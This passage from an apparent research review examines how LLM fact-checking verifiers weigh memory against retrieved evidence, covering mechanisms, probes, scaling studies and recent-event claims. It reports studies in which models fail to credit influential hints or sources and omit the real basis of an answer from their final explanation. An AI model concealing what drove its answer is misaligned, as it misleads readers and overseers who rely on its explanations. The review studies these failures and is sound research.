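Naming the authority was also easy because it appeared in the question, whereas a verifier has to choose its citation from several passages. Swapping the authority changes both the question and the source, but a fact-checking experiment can change only the evidence and keep the claim fixed. Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about explanations, since models routinely named the right rule whether or not they reached the right verdict.

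### Asking the model which source it used

A simpler approach would be to ask the model whether its answer depended on the material it was given. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with removal tests in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if that answer came up at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if it came up at least three times.

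Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of other suggestions it left out. Guessing scores 0.50, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.66.

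These figures concern suggestions from users, and a verifier citing documents may err differently. Most models failed to mention a suggestion that had changed their answer. In fact-checking, the main concern is the opposite error, crediting a passage that did not affect the verdict, and a prompt that demands a citation encourages it. GPT-5 mini's 65% figure is a closer parallel to this error.

Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues took answers from four open models, used removal tests to find which information had mattered, and rewrote only the final line of each answer to name it. Training on these corrected answers raised the models' scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training also covered retrieved passages. Training only on user suggestions worsened reports about other kinds of information. After the full training, Qwen3-8B still got about one report in six wrong,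 mostly by confusing agreement with dependence, as in the second row of the Berlin table.

It is also unclear what a model draws on when it reports the source of its answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, then asked whether each answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Models store intermediate results as they process text and use them to process later words, so the researchers could change these results between the answer and the question about its source.

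Replacing the document after the models had answered never changed their reports, even though they could quote the new document. But when Afendulev and colleagues copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run with the same wording, the report always matched that other run. The reports therefore depended on information stored while the models answered the question, not on re-reading the document.

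Afendulev and colleagues' results don't settle whether that leftover information reflects which source the model used or only that a relevant document was available. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models credited the document, although they could also answer "Paris" without it. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, that would be a false attribution. Afendulev and colleagues also discarded runs in which the report didn't match the one they expected for that kind of document, so their results can't show how reliable such reports are.

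*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six Gemma and Llama models could keep track of where information in a conversation came from. They were almost always right when asked in a single exchange, but their pattern of errors changed when they were asked after a delay. A fact-checking system that asks a verifier about its sources should therefore probably do so immediately. However, remembering where text came from is easier than identifying what decided a verdict.

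## How memory and evidence compete inside the network

Researchers who have a model's parameters can examine the computation behind its verdicts, citations and reports about its sources, and change parts of that computation while the model runs.

### What researchers measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, unlike parameters, which stay the same for every input. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose internals researchers often study, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

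Each layer updates the hidden state by addition:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term m(l) comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The last token's final hidden state determines the next word, which for a verifier may be the verdict.

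Researchers track how an answer forms by applying the model's word-prediction step to the hidden states of layers before the last. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, though it can be unreliable in early layers.

### Recalling and copying

If a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, a model can recall "Paris" or copy "Rome". *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which feed-forward blocks store facts and attention heads retrieve them. Copying depends on induction, a learned process in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what followed it.

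Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set recall from memory against copying from the prompt, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the copied word (here "Google") above the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Two attention heads in its late layers countered this by attending to the false word and lowering its score, but they did little to raise the score of the true word.

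Ortu and colleagues then made the weight these two heads gave to the false word five times larger. This changed two of the model's 33,264 attention values and raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) called the heads that retrieve the stored answer "memory heads" and those that retrieve the answer in the prompt "context heads". Across eight models answering questions about capitals, switching off the heads that worked against the desired source raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

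Switching off heads sometimes worked where an instruction failed. When the false capital appeared in a longer document, LLaMA2-7B gave it as the answer only 4.0% of the time. Telling the model to answer from the document lowered this to 2.2%, while switching off heads raised it to 73.4%. With a one-sentence context, the instruction alone brought the figure to 96.6%.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one statement that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model copied this answer from the agreeing statement instead of retrieving it through the country's name. If a verifier does the same with conflicting search results, its memory may determine which passage it uses, and a citation of that passage would be partly faithful.

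### How later work revised the picture

Several later studies support the general account. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to 31 models and found that the remembered and copied answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that a small set of attention heads in the upper layers settles a similar conflict in models that process images. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites causal evidence that override can arise either when copying heads fail to retain the text they attended to or when feed-forward blocks write stored knowledge over it.

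Later work gives less support to the idea of a dedicated memory head. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false statement in Ortu and colleagues' prompts with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads thought to recall facts then made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the attention values by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied by ten.

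These heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether the copied statement is true or false. Strengthening them in a verifier might protect correct closed-book verdicts from false evidence, but it would probably also stop accurate evidence from correcting wrong ones.

Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains the name of its developer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on those prompts and 23% of the time on the rest.

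A head's role can also change with the input. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. When a coherent paragraph made the same false claim, removing two of those heads lowered that probability. For one of them, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17.

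The benefits of interventions didn't reliably add up when they were combined, either. Against coherent false paragraphs, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but with the top ten off it fell back to 0.14. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which changes what they do.

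The original intervention also did not transfer well to a newer model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia, but on Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of intervention raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the mechanism is spread over more attention heads in that model, or the logit lens failed to find the important ones.

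Rewording the prompt can have as large an effect as changing the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues gave GPT-2 a question instead of a sentence to complete, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 50%, slightly more than when they changed the heads and kept the original wording. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, switching between a question and a sentence beginning "Of course" changed Qwen3-14B's use of memory by 95 percentage points. Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%. Other model families often changed in the opposite direction.

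These experiments measure a competition between two words, one of which is already in the prompt. A verifier has to compare a newspaper article with the claim and then choose a label such as "refuted", which it usually can't copy from the article. The heads that copy "Rome" may therefore matter much less to its verdict.

### Measurements on a fact-checker

Deng and colleagues compared a verifier's internal activity under two prompts. One supplied a document and told the model to check a claim strictly against it. The other supplied only the claim and told the model to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they ranked the network's neurons, its individual computing units, by activation strength and kept the strongest ones that together made up 90% of the total. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

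They take the neurons specific to the closed-book prompt as a sign of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence. But the prompts also differ in instructions, length and whether they include a document, any of which could activate different neurons. The overlap is just as hard to interpret, because many neurons may respond strongly to almost any English text. It should be compared with the overlap between two unrelated tasks, or between two closed-book prompts that differ only in wording.

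Their second measurement follows the deletion of cited evidence. It uses the last token's final-layer hidden state, just before the model begins its answer. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be that state with all the evidence, h⁽ʳ⁾ the state after r rounds of deletion, and h⁽ᴷ⁾ the state under the closed-book prompt. The alignment score is

Dir⁽ʳ⁾ = cos(h⁽ʳ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾, h⁽ᴷ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾).

The first difference is how the state moves when evidence is deleted. The second points from the full-evidence state to the closed-book state. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

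On SciFact, untrained Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 0.427 to 0.456 as evidence was removed. Its score also rose on FEVER and Check-COVID. After training meant to make the verifier depend on evidence, its SciFact score stayed near 0.430. Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained verifier reverts to parametric knowledge when evidence is removed.

The change on SciFact is small, equivalent to the angle between the two differences narrowing from 64.7 to 62.9 degrees. The level of the score means little by itself, because both differences start from h⁽⁰⁾. If the three states were equally far apart, the angle would be 60 degrees and the cosine would be 0.5, even though the state after deletion would be no closer to the closed-book state than to the original one. Both SciFact scores are below 0.5.

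Some of the rise would also be expected regardless of how the model uses its memory, because deleting sentences leaves a shorter input with less evidence, which is more like the closed-book prompt. The flatter scores after training show that this resemblance doesn't make every verifier's hidden state drift. However, the training also taught the model to answer "not enough information" when evidence is missing, and a hidden state measured just before the answer probably reflects the answer the model is about to give.

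The verdicts also count against Deng and colleagues' interpretation, because by the fourth round of deletion the untrained verifier had changed nearly all its correct SciFact verdicts, mostly to "not enough information".

A better comparison would use the same instruction in both conditions and replace the deleted sentences with unrelated text of equal length. If the drift remained, differences in length or instructions could not explain it. The result would still be a correlation, because Deng and colleagues do not report changing the hidden state and observing the verdict.

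### An intervention that would settle the question

The decisive test would change the suspected memory signal while keeping the evidence fixed. In the Brackwater example, the June article reports that Ines Lind is mayor, but the verifier still returns "refuted", the verdict it gave without evidence. An experimenter could estimate a memory direction from other claims, subtract it from the hidden state and check whether the verdict changes to "supported".

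That result alone could mean that subtracting the direction makes every verdict more favourable. The same subtraction should therefore also turn "supported" into "refuted" when memory wrongly accepts a claim that the evidence contradicts. It should leave verdicts unchanged when memory and evidence agree, and random changes of the same size should have little effect. Adding the direction should make memory override evidence where it had not before.

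Afendulev and colleagues have done something close to this for simple factual questions. They took the values that attention heads store for later use and averaged the difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = mean(V with supporting document − V with irrelevant document)

The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of d and tested the effect on kinds of fact they had not used to calculate d. In the two models tested, changing the stored values by three times the average difference after the model had answered reversed 98.9% to 100% of its reports about the source of its answer. Random changes of equal size reversed at most 1.1%.

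Applying the same directions while the model was answering also changed the source of its answer, for example from the document's "Tokyo" to the remembered "Paris". This effect was weaker and depended on the prompt. It is causal evidence that the stored values influence the choice of source, although d may partly reflect simply whether relevant evidence is present. Deng and colleagues' study of verifiers includes no comparable result.

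### Flagging an override in a running system

A detector doesn't need to find the cause of an override if it can recognise a reliable sign of one. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to tell remembered answers from answers found in the prompt. They built the training examples in two ways:

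- If the model already knew a name, they removed it from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to recall it.
- If the model didn't know the name, they left it in the passage, so the model had to read it.

The best probes reached a macro F1 of about 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. Probes that used the first generated token still reached 0.92 to 0.93, so a system might be able to flag a case before the verifier writes its explanation.

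In these examples, though, the model never had both sources available, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the name was familiar or whether the passage contained it. During an override, the verifier has both a remembered verdict and contrary evidence. Brink and colleagues also tested their probes on an existing set of conflicting prompts. Without retraining, the probes outperformed one from earlier work, but those prompts were not fact-checks.

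Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, caution that their internal detector can't certify which source produced a particular answer. It looks for signs that a document was in the model's training data. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses another possible signal, the amount by which feed-forward blocks change the model's word predictions. A large change suggests that stored knowledge contributed, but a verifier may need that knowledge to understand the evidence.

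A probe should also do better than a simple reading of the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible text could match or beat probes trained on hidden states at judging the correctness of free-form answers. For a verifier, the probe should be compared with a baseline that uses the claim, the closed-book verdict and the explanation.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if overrides were rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 verdicts are overrides, and a detector catches 92% of them but also wrongly flags 8% of the other verdicts. It would flag about 18 overrides and 78 other verdicts, so roughly four in five alerts would be false.

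Running the verifier once without evidence would remove some of these alerts, since an override always matches the closed-book verdict. The system would still have to check whether the evidence warrants a different verdict. All of this requires access to hidden states, which a newsroom normally doesn't have when it uses a commercial model through its public interface.

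## Whether larger and newer models follow the evidence more

If larger models let parametric knowledge override retrieved evidence less often, switching to one would be a simple remedy for a newsroom that can't inspect a model's hidden states. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether they do, largely because the studies define success differently.

### Memory strength and the findings of 2024

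In 2024 the problem seemed to be getting worse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly a model holds an answer, which they called memory strength. They asked each question in seven different wordings, without evidence, and grouped the answers that agreed. If N(i) of the n answers fall into group i, the memory strength of the question is

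S = Σ (N(i)/n) · log(N(i)/n).

The score is 0 when all seven answers agree and becomes more negative as they diverge. It is −0.41 when six answers match and one differs, and −1.95 when all seven differ. PAVE's confidence check repeats a single wording ten times, so it can miss an answer that depends on how the question is phrased. Neither measure shows whether the answer is correct.

Li and colleagues then showed each model a sentence that contradicted its answer and let it choose the remembered answer, the sentence's answer or "uncertain". All six models kept the remembered answer more often when the memory was stronger. Larger models also had more strong memories. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 50% of the time, compared with 19% for the older ChatGPT.

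Larger models don't always override the evidence more. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six models, yet on the same questions it kept 26% of its answers, more than any model except GPT-4. GPT-4's resistance depended on the evidence being a single bare sentence. When Li and colleagues repeated that sentence, GPT-4's share of remembered answers fell from 50% to 20%, about the same as ChatGPT's.

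*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported a steeper trend and used it to argue for a new training method. The researchers took accurate passages about well-known subjects, replaced the key names and asked models questions about them. Llama 2 7B gave the altered answer 61.5% of the time, Llama 2 13B 55.3%, Llama 3 8B 35.8% and GPT-4o 12.1%. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the drop between them. Bi and colleagues concluded that more advanced models had become more confident in their own knowledge.

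Their test contains only false passages and counts any departure from them as a failure. One of the harder questions is who is head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, the English footballer, holds citizenship. The altered text makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States, so the required answer is Komšić. A model fails if it answers "Charles III" or if it reports the text's claim and then corrects it. A fact-checker that warned readers about such a passage would be useful, but it would get no credit on this test.

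The choice of score matters even within one set of results. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.5 kept its remembered answer only 2% of the time on Natural Questions but chose "uncertain" 42% of the time. Its performance looks excellent when only remembered answers count as failures, but mediocre when the score also penalizes other answers that depart from the text.

### Opposite trends in the same models

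Three of the 2024 studies tested Llama 2 at more than one size. The table shows how often the models gave the remembered answer, as a share of answers that matched either memory or the contradicting text.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Larger Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with swapped names (Bi and colleagues) | 29.4% | 34.4% (13B) |
| One sentence, Natural Questions (Li and colleagues) | 7.2% | 3.1% (70B) |
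| One sentence, PopQA (Li and colleagues) | 0.4% | 1.1% (70B) |
| Two opposing passages, the contradicting one last (*ConflictBank*) | 56.4% | 39.0% (70B) |

The last row comes from *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gave each model one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. Averaged over three kinds of conflict, the share of answers that matched the model's memory fell by 5.12% from the 7B to the 13B model and by a further 6.37% at 70B. Su and colleagues describe this as larger models being more susceptible to conflicting knowledge, though Bi and colleagues would have called the same behaviour more faithful. Passage order may explain part of the drop, because larger models tended to favour whichever passage came last.

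*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports the opposite of *ConflictBank*'s trend in models that process images. In the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, larger models generally stayed closer to their internal knowledge, even when the conflict was between two outside sources.

Differences in what models know explain some of these contradictions. A small model may appear to follow the evidence only because it never learned a conflicting answer. Su and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that each model could already answer. Fouilhé and colleagues measured what their 31 models knew before showing them false statements.

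Across those 31 models, size and the use of remembered answers had a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more. The correlation was 0.81 for questions about who wrote a book, but the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not answer any of these from memory. For capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models could mostly recall, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.43. Some link with size remains, but much of the stronger correlation for books probably reflects how many facts the models had stored.

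Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also affected how often models used remembered answers. It lowered this rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. Any comparison of an older assistant with a newer one therefore mixes the effects of size, knowledge and post-training.

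### Following the text and choosing the right source

In PAVE, Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that larger models did better. The margin (correction rate plus persistence rate, minus 1) rose with size, reaching 0.50 at 70B. Persistence fell between the 3B and 8B models but recovered at 70B, where the correction rate also rose markedly.

A model can improve on this score while getting worse on the one Bi and colleagues used. Suppose a small and a large verifier each judge 200 claims from memory, 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly. Each then receives a false passage for every claim it judged correctly and an accurate passage for every claim it judged incorrectly.

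| | Small verifier | Large verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False passages followed | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Accurate passages followed | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Persistence rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Correction rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Margin | −0.10 | +0.40 |

On a test made up only of false passages, evidence-following would drop from 70% for the smaller verifier to 40% for the large one, while the margin measured by PAVE would rise by 0.50. Over all 200 passages, the two verifiers follow the text almost equally often (130 and 120 times), but the large one is better at following the accurate passages and rejecting the false ones. Bi and colleagues' results can't show that newer models ignore accurate evidence, because their test contains no accurate passages that contradict the models' memory.

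The two scores don't explain every disagreement. Llama 3 8B followed the altered text 35.8% of the time in Bi and colleagues' test, but in PAVE it changed about 70% of its correct verdicts when shown false evidence. Those figures measure nearly the same behaviour, so the difference must come from the passages, the prompts and the format of the answers. PAVE allows only two verdicts, and some of its false passages contradict the original evidence more broadly than a swapped name does.

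PAVE's scaling figures may not use the same scale as its main results. The main results give Llama 3 8B a margin of −0.661, but the discussion of the scaling curve mentions negative margins only for the 1B and 3B models. At 70B, where the margin is 0.50, correction and persistence average 75% if that is an ordinary margin, or 62.5% if it is the sum of separate margins for confident and uncertain verdicts, as in the main results.

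The curve covers only one model family, and margins can differ widely between families at almost the same size: in the main test, Mistral-7B has a margin of −0.190 and Llama 3 8B has −0.661. Correction rates are also hard to compare across sizes, because each model is tested on its own errors, and the claims a larger model gets wrong may be harder. Scoring all four Llama models on claims they all got wrong from memory would make the comparison fairer.

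### Size when the evidence is missing

Deng and colleagues concluded from their deletion experiments that dependence on evidence does not come from scale or general reasoning ability alone. Yet in their only comparison within a model family, between two Qwen-2.5 models, the larger model depended more on the evidence. The table shows each model's Immediate Sensitivity, the share of starting accuracy lost after the first deletion.

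| Dataset | Sensitivity, Qwen-2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Qwen-2.5-32B | Starting accuracy, 7B and 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 60% | 67% | 82% and 83% |
| SciFact | 62% | 74% | 77% and 76% |
| Check-COVID | 53% | 69% | 84% and 84% |
| Climate-FEVER | 55% | 80% | 63% and 52% |

The two models started with almost the same accuracy on the first three datasets, so a general reluctance to decide can't explain the 32B model's greater sensitivity there. That reluctance may explain the difference on Climate-FEVER, where the 32B model got far fewer claims right even with all the evidence.

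Their conclusion still holds, because training made a much bigger difference than size. Llama-3.1-8B had a sensitivity of about 11% after standard training on FEVER and 99% after training that included examples with the evidence removed. Scale may help, but a small model with suitable training depended on evidence far more than an ordinary model four times its size.

Pavlíček and colleagues' comparison of Qwen 3.5 models agrees with the Qwen-2.5 results. The 27B model reached fewer definite verdicts than the 9B model when given unrelated passages, but it also reached fewer when given the right evidence. Adjusted for that caution, the larger model still relied more on the evidence, though its advantage was smaller than in the raw counts. It reached definite verdicts 14% as often with unrelated passages as with the right evidence, compared with 21% for the 9B model.

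That caution does not depend on size alone. With the right evidence, the 27B Qwen model decided 146 of the 300 claims and Google's Gemma 4 31B decided 159, but Nvidia's similarly sized Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B decided only 79. The models were right on 72% to 81% of the claims they decided.

Other work finds that grounding does not improve steadily with model size. *EvidenceRL* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B gave answers better grounded in the evidence than Gemma 3 12B did, on both medical and legal questions. In *From Verdict to Process* (2026), a study of fact verification, scores also do not rise steadily with size. The paper suggests that this may be because larger verifiers rely more on memory, but it does not measure that effect.

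### How the scorer changes the result

When answers are free text, the apparent effect also depends on which model scores them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* had nine open models turn data into sentences. Swapping names and dates in the data lowered faithfulness scores by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by three to four times as much when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was.

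Human annotations give good reason to prefer Kimi's smaller figure. On a held-out sample, Kimi's weighted kappa with the annotators was 0.711, where 1 is perfect agreement, while DeepSeek's was 0.350. But compared with the human scores, Kimi still overrated sentences based on true data by 0.35 points and those based on swapped data by 0.16. That difference of 0.19 is several times the effect Kimi was used to measure, so there may be no real effect.

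Any effect was smallest in the largest models. Swapped data lowered the scores Kimi gave by about 0.02 points for models with more than 100 billion parameters and about 0.07 for the smallest models. The largest models were also among the best at recognising which data was false, so noticing an error did not stop them from reproducing it when the task called for that. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout writing the correct year, 1620, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Writing a sentence from data also differs from giving a verdict, because the model doesn't have to decide whether the data is true.

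Model size also doesn't clearly predict whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The number of parameters each model uses per token explained only about 7% of this variation.

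Other differences among the 12 models, which come from nine families, could easily hide a modest effect of size. The two OLMo models offer a closer comparison, but the result depends on the scorer. The 32B model acknowledged hints more often than the 7B model when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge (81.0% against 56.9%), but less often when the scorer was a combination of keyword rules and three other judges (71.9% against 80.2%).

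A reader of a fact-check normally sees only the final explanation, not the reasoning before it. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A verifier could likewise leave the real basis of its verdict out of its explanation, although these hints were not retrieved evidence.

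### The newest models tested

The newest closed models with results on direct conflicts are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested them and three other models on 450 PopQA questions, each preceded by one false sentence. Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

The tests are too different to show that models have completely reversed in the two years since GPT-4o's 12.1% in Bi and colleagues' test. *Three Regimes* used many obscure subjects, for which a model may have had no stored answer, and placed the false sentence directly before the question. It also scored answers by searching for the false name, so an answer that mentioned the name only to reject it may have counted as following the sentence.

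Memory had more influence when the models had already given an answer. In a second version, each model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation, followed by a message announcing that a new source disagreed. Claude then followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The announcement itself may have made the models less likely to follow the source. Still, a fact-checking system should probably ask for any closed-book verdict in a separate conversation.

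In this second version, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known, as the work on memory strength predicts. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for subjects with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 53.8% of the time for those with the most-viewed.

Recent models do very well when an accurate document supplies a fact they lack. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, 98 questions about Mexican regulations. They got 16% to 36% right from memory and 97% to 100% right with the official text. The closed-book prompt let the models abstain, so they may have declined to answer many of the questions they missed. The test therefore shows that documents can fill gaps in memory, but it is much weaker evidence that they can correct a firmly held mistake.

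None of the studies of model size or release date cited here tested Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 models or any Gemini model after 2.5 on conflicts between memory and evidence. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from short factual questions paired with false context, so they don't show how often those models would reject accurate evidence when checking a claim.

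## Claims about recent events

People often want a claim checked because it concerns a recent event, the kind of event a language model has the least information about. Retrieval is meant to supply the missing information. How well it does so depends partly on whether the model's parametric knowledge includes an outdated fact, information about something similar, or nothing that seems relevant.

### What memory contributes

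In the Brackwater example, suppose the verifier, whose training data ends in February 2026, has to check three claims in July.

| Claim | What the model remembers | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Lind is the mayor | Owen Pryce is the mayor | The fact has changed |
| A fire destroyed the grain store in June | Nothing about a fire | The event is wholly new |
| The regatta took place on 14 June | The regatta is always on the second Sunday in June | The event is new but resembles something known |

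To judge the claim about the mayor correctly, a model must rely on the accurate evidence rather than the specific wrong answer it learned in training. The Wikipedia edits in VitaminC include many changes of this kind, but a current model may have learned both versions of the sentence.

The verifier has no stored knowledge of the grain store fire. If it must choose between "supported" and "refuted", it will still return a closed-book verdict, and that verdict will be "refuted" if it treats events it has no record of as events that didn't happen. Keeping that verdict despite a good newspaper report of the fire would meet the definition of override, even without a remembered fact that conflicts with the report.

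The model can make a sensible guess about the regatta. The guess becomes a problem only if the organisers postponed the event, because an accurate report would then contradict it.

In a real example of such a guess, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about the claim that Everton, an English football club, would play its last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025. The model gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, then classified the claim as supported. It had information about the club's plan to move to a new stadium, and the date fitted the end of a football season. The claim was true. Sun and colleagues call the answer a hallucination, but the inference was reasonable, and the model's mistake was to treat it as confirmation.

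### Verdicts without evidence

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, measured how much worse models do on recent claims when they can't search. They assembled about 6,000 claims, mostly from fact-checking sites, let models answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and compared the results for claims from before 2024 with those for claims from 2025.

The table shows macro F1, which has a maximum of 100, and the Matthews correlation between verdicts and labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the score for older claims first and recent claims second.

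| Model | Macro F1 | Correlation | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 → 64.4 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 6% → 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 → 48.7 | 0.41 → −0.02 | 8% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9 → 45.4 | 0.36 → −0.07 | 8% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 → 48.5 | 0.33 → 0.00 | 11% → 29% |

Without retrieved evidence, GPT-4o abstained more often on the recent claims, but it still gave a definite verdict on 71% of them, and those verdicts were no more accurate than guesses. A verifier like this therefore has a nearly useless verdict on most recent claims before it processes any evidence.

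The size of the drop is less certain, because the older group probably contains more settled facts about science and history, which are easier whatever their date. The recent group also seems small. Every model's rate of "unknown" answers there is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests about 400 claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest drop, perhaps because its knowledge runs to October 2024, which is closer to the events than the cutoffs of some older models.

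Models can do better than chance on a new event if they have relevant background knowledge. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this with eight events from after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about the events, and the researchers collected 40 true ones. They separately asked GPT-4o-mini the basis for its judgement of each claim. It reported no reliable factual basis for 108 of the false claims and relevant general knowledge for 122. The other ten fell into two minor categories.

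GPT-4o-mini then rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while playing the part of 50 simulated American adults. It rated the true claims 0.28 points higher than the false claims for which it had no basis, and 1.27 points higher than those for which it had general knowledge. Judging by the overall averages, Guo and colleagues used the same true claims in both comparisons. The difference therefore comes from the false claims, which the model rated about a point lower when it had general knowledge of the topic.

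General knowledge thus helped GPT-4o-mini doubt invented news. But the probe relied on the model's own account of its reasons, which may be inaccurate. The comparison also groups only the false claims by the model's prior knowledge, so it can't show how often judging by plausibility leads to errors on true claims. A model that rejects whatever doesn't fit its general knowledge will also reject true reports of very surprising events.

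### Accurate evidence rejected

PAVE, the test that produced the correction and persistence rates, has a separate part on recent events. Sun and colleagues took 3,995 true claims about 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's daily list of current events and paired them with passages from related Wikipedia articles. They scored each model only on claims it had got wrong without evidence. Every claim was true and the models could answer only "support" or "refute", so a model's initial answer to each scored claim was always "refute".

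The next table shows how often the models kept a wrong verdict after receiving accurate evidence. As in the main test, it separates confident closed-book verdicts from uncertain ones.

| Model | Still wrong with evidence | Confident errors corrected | Uncertain errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 90.9% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 68.3% |
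| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 28.7% | 24.4% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 24.4% | 27.5% |

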